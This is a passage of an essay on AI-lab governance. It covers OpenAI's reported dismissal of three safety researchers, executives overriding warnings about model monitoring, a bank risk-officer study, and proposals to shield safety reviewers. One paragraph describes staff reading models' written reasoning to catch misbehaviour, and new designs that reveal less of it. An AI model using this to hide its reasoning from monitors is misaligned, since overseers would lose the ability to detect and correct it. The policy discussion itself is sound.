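Contracts can stop people from criticising a company after they leave, too. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company. Anthropic's current scaling policy bars it from using non-disparagement terms to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that such a term exists.

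### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on monitoring its models. Korbak says he was the company's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

All three had argued inside OpenAI that some new model designs could be harder to understand or control. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, and staff read it to catch misbehaviour. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, Balesni wrote a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he removed company secrets and had permission before he shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then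 chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. The company dismissed them a week later.

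OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their note in full. The leaders denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

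The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that managers told him they had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

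Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own version. OpenAI's January policy lists using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct, but Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many employees use them, a company can enforce the rule against people it already wants to remove. An independent investigator could check whether OpenAI did this by finding out how it treated other staff who used them.

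The policy also lets employees report to government bodies without telling OpenAI first, but it doesn't similarly protect talking to evaluators such as METR. Staff whose job includes those conversations need to know exactly what they may share and how. Korbak has asked companies to write rules for this.

A week after the dismissals, the three wrote to OpenAI's leadership, including the SSC and the SAG, that the company's communications about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later said colleagues had told him this themselves, but his evidence is second-hand, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The company evidently tolerated a good deal of open disagreement before October. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the researchers' claim that nearly 400 employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide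 slowdown.

A dismissal can frighten people even if the company had a good reason for it. Suppose a reviewer would lose $3 million in shares if dismissed, and thinks a strong objection carries a 5% chance of this. Objecting then has an expected cost of $150,000. If three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody can explain, the reviewer might raise that estimate to 10%, doubling the expected cost to $300,000. In the running example, the objection could avoid $60 million of expected harm, but the reviewer would see almost none of that benefit.

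A clear written explanation would reduce this fear, because other employees could see which conduct to avoid. OpenAI wrote that it generally keeps employment matters private, which usually protects the people it dismisses. But the three researchers had already discussed their cases in public, so privacy is a weaker reason for silence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a similar dispute in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

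The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with outside evaluators, but the company signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November.

### Losing influence without losing the job

Management can also keep reviewers in their jobs but ignore what they report. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter says that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

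The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, so it is indirect. If it is accurate, launch dates did affect the safety of OpenAI's tests, even if they played no part in the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. These employees needed a way to take their disagreement to someone who could overrule the executives. An anonymous hotline wouldn't have helped, because the executives had already heard them.

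A reorganisation can also weaken reviewers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. A spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but in both accounts senior staff lead the work on each subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

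It matters more that someone combines the specialists' evidence than whether this still counts as a team. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research could be more dangerous than either specialist's report suggests. Jain may well combine the evidence, and a single head of safety could have more influence with executives than a separate team did. But if specialists' warnings reach the SAG and the board only through one executive, that person's judgement, workload and standing with management matter a great deal. OpenAI could largely settle the argument by publishing who writes the combined assessment and whether specialists can take a disagreement directly to the SSC.

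### What happened at banks with stronger risk officers

AI developers' review bodies are too new and too private for anyone to measure whether stronger reviewers reduce risk. Banks provide better data. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large, publicly traded US bank holding companies.

A company scored higher on a risk management index if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board risk committee met often and had an independent member with banking experience.

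Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better operating results and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning smaller average losses on their shares' worst days. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next. Strong risk officers therefore don't seem to have made these companies less profitable.

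It is hard to tell whether strong risk officers caused the safer lending. A cautious chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans, in which case the officer might have made little difference. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by using the previous year's score and allowing for lasting differences between companies. But a change in attitude could still have affected both the officer's status and the company's lending. Companies that planned to take more risk might also have hired stronger officers to manage it, which would make the officers seem less effective than they were.

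The study moderately supports giving an AI developer's head of safety high rank, good pay and an active board committee to work with. It offers less support for fixed terms or protection from dismissal, which the index didn't measure. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because banks find out within a few years whether their loans were bad, whereas an AI developer could take a reckless risk many times before anything went wrong.

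### How to protect reviewers

The head of safety could report to both the chief executive and the board's safety committee, and meet regularly with the committee without management present. Reporting only to the board would give more independence, but product teams might then treat safety staff as inspectors and tell them less.

The committee should also have to approve the dismissal, demotion or transfer of senior reviewers. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, recommended in 2015 that a bank's board or its risk committee approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank disclose it. If OpenAI had had such a rule, and it had covered employees at the three researchers' level, SSC members could have examined the evidence against them before the company acted. A company could still suspend someone's access immediately if it suspected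 a leak.

Fixed terms would help members of management committees such as the SAG, whose members currently need management to reappoint them every year. With a single three-year term, they would not have to please anyone to stay, though a poor reviewer would be harder to replace. Because members would eventually return to ordinary jobs under the executives they had opposed, the committee's power over demotions should continue to cover them for a year or two after their terms end.

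Pay is harder to fix. If a delay lowers the share price by 2%, a reviewer with $3 million in shares loses $60,000. A company could pay reviewers in cash, but few good people would take a job without shares while the company's value was rising quickly. A more practical rule would let reviewers keep their unvested shares after a dismissal unless an independent panel found serious misconduct. This would remove most of the $150,000 expected cost in the earlier example, although the reviewer would still lose money if the share price fell.

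*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* also suggests financial bonuses for compliance. Bonuses for a clean record could easily backfire, because they would give staff a reason to hide breaches. A bonus for thorough work, judged by someone outside the product teams, would be safer.

None of this helps much if management can ignore objections. Anthropic already sends internal feedback on its risk reports to the board and the trust, but directors who receive 50 comments may miss the most important one. A company could let each reviewer mark one objection per release for the directors' attention. Management would have to answer it in writing before the release, and directors would see both the objection and the reply. Reviewers would probably save this for serious doubts, since they could use it only once per release.

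A board can check whether these protections work by tracking what happens to people who object. Suppose that over two years, 12 reviewers formally opposed a launch, and five of them left within a year of objecting. If 10% of similar staff leave each year and objectors left at the same rate, the chance of at least five leaving would be about 0.4%. Some may have left because they no longer trusted the company, not because they were pushed out, so the directors should ask them why they left.
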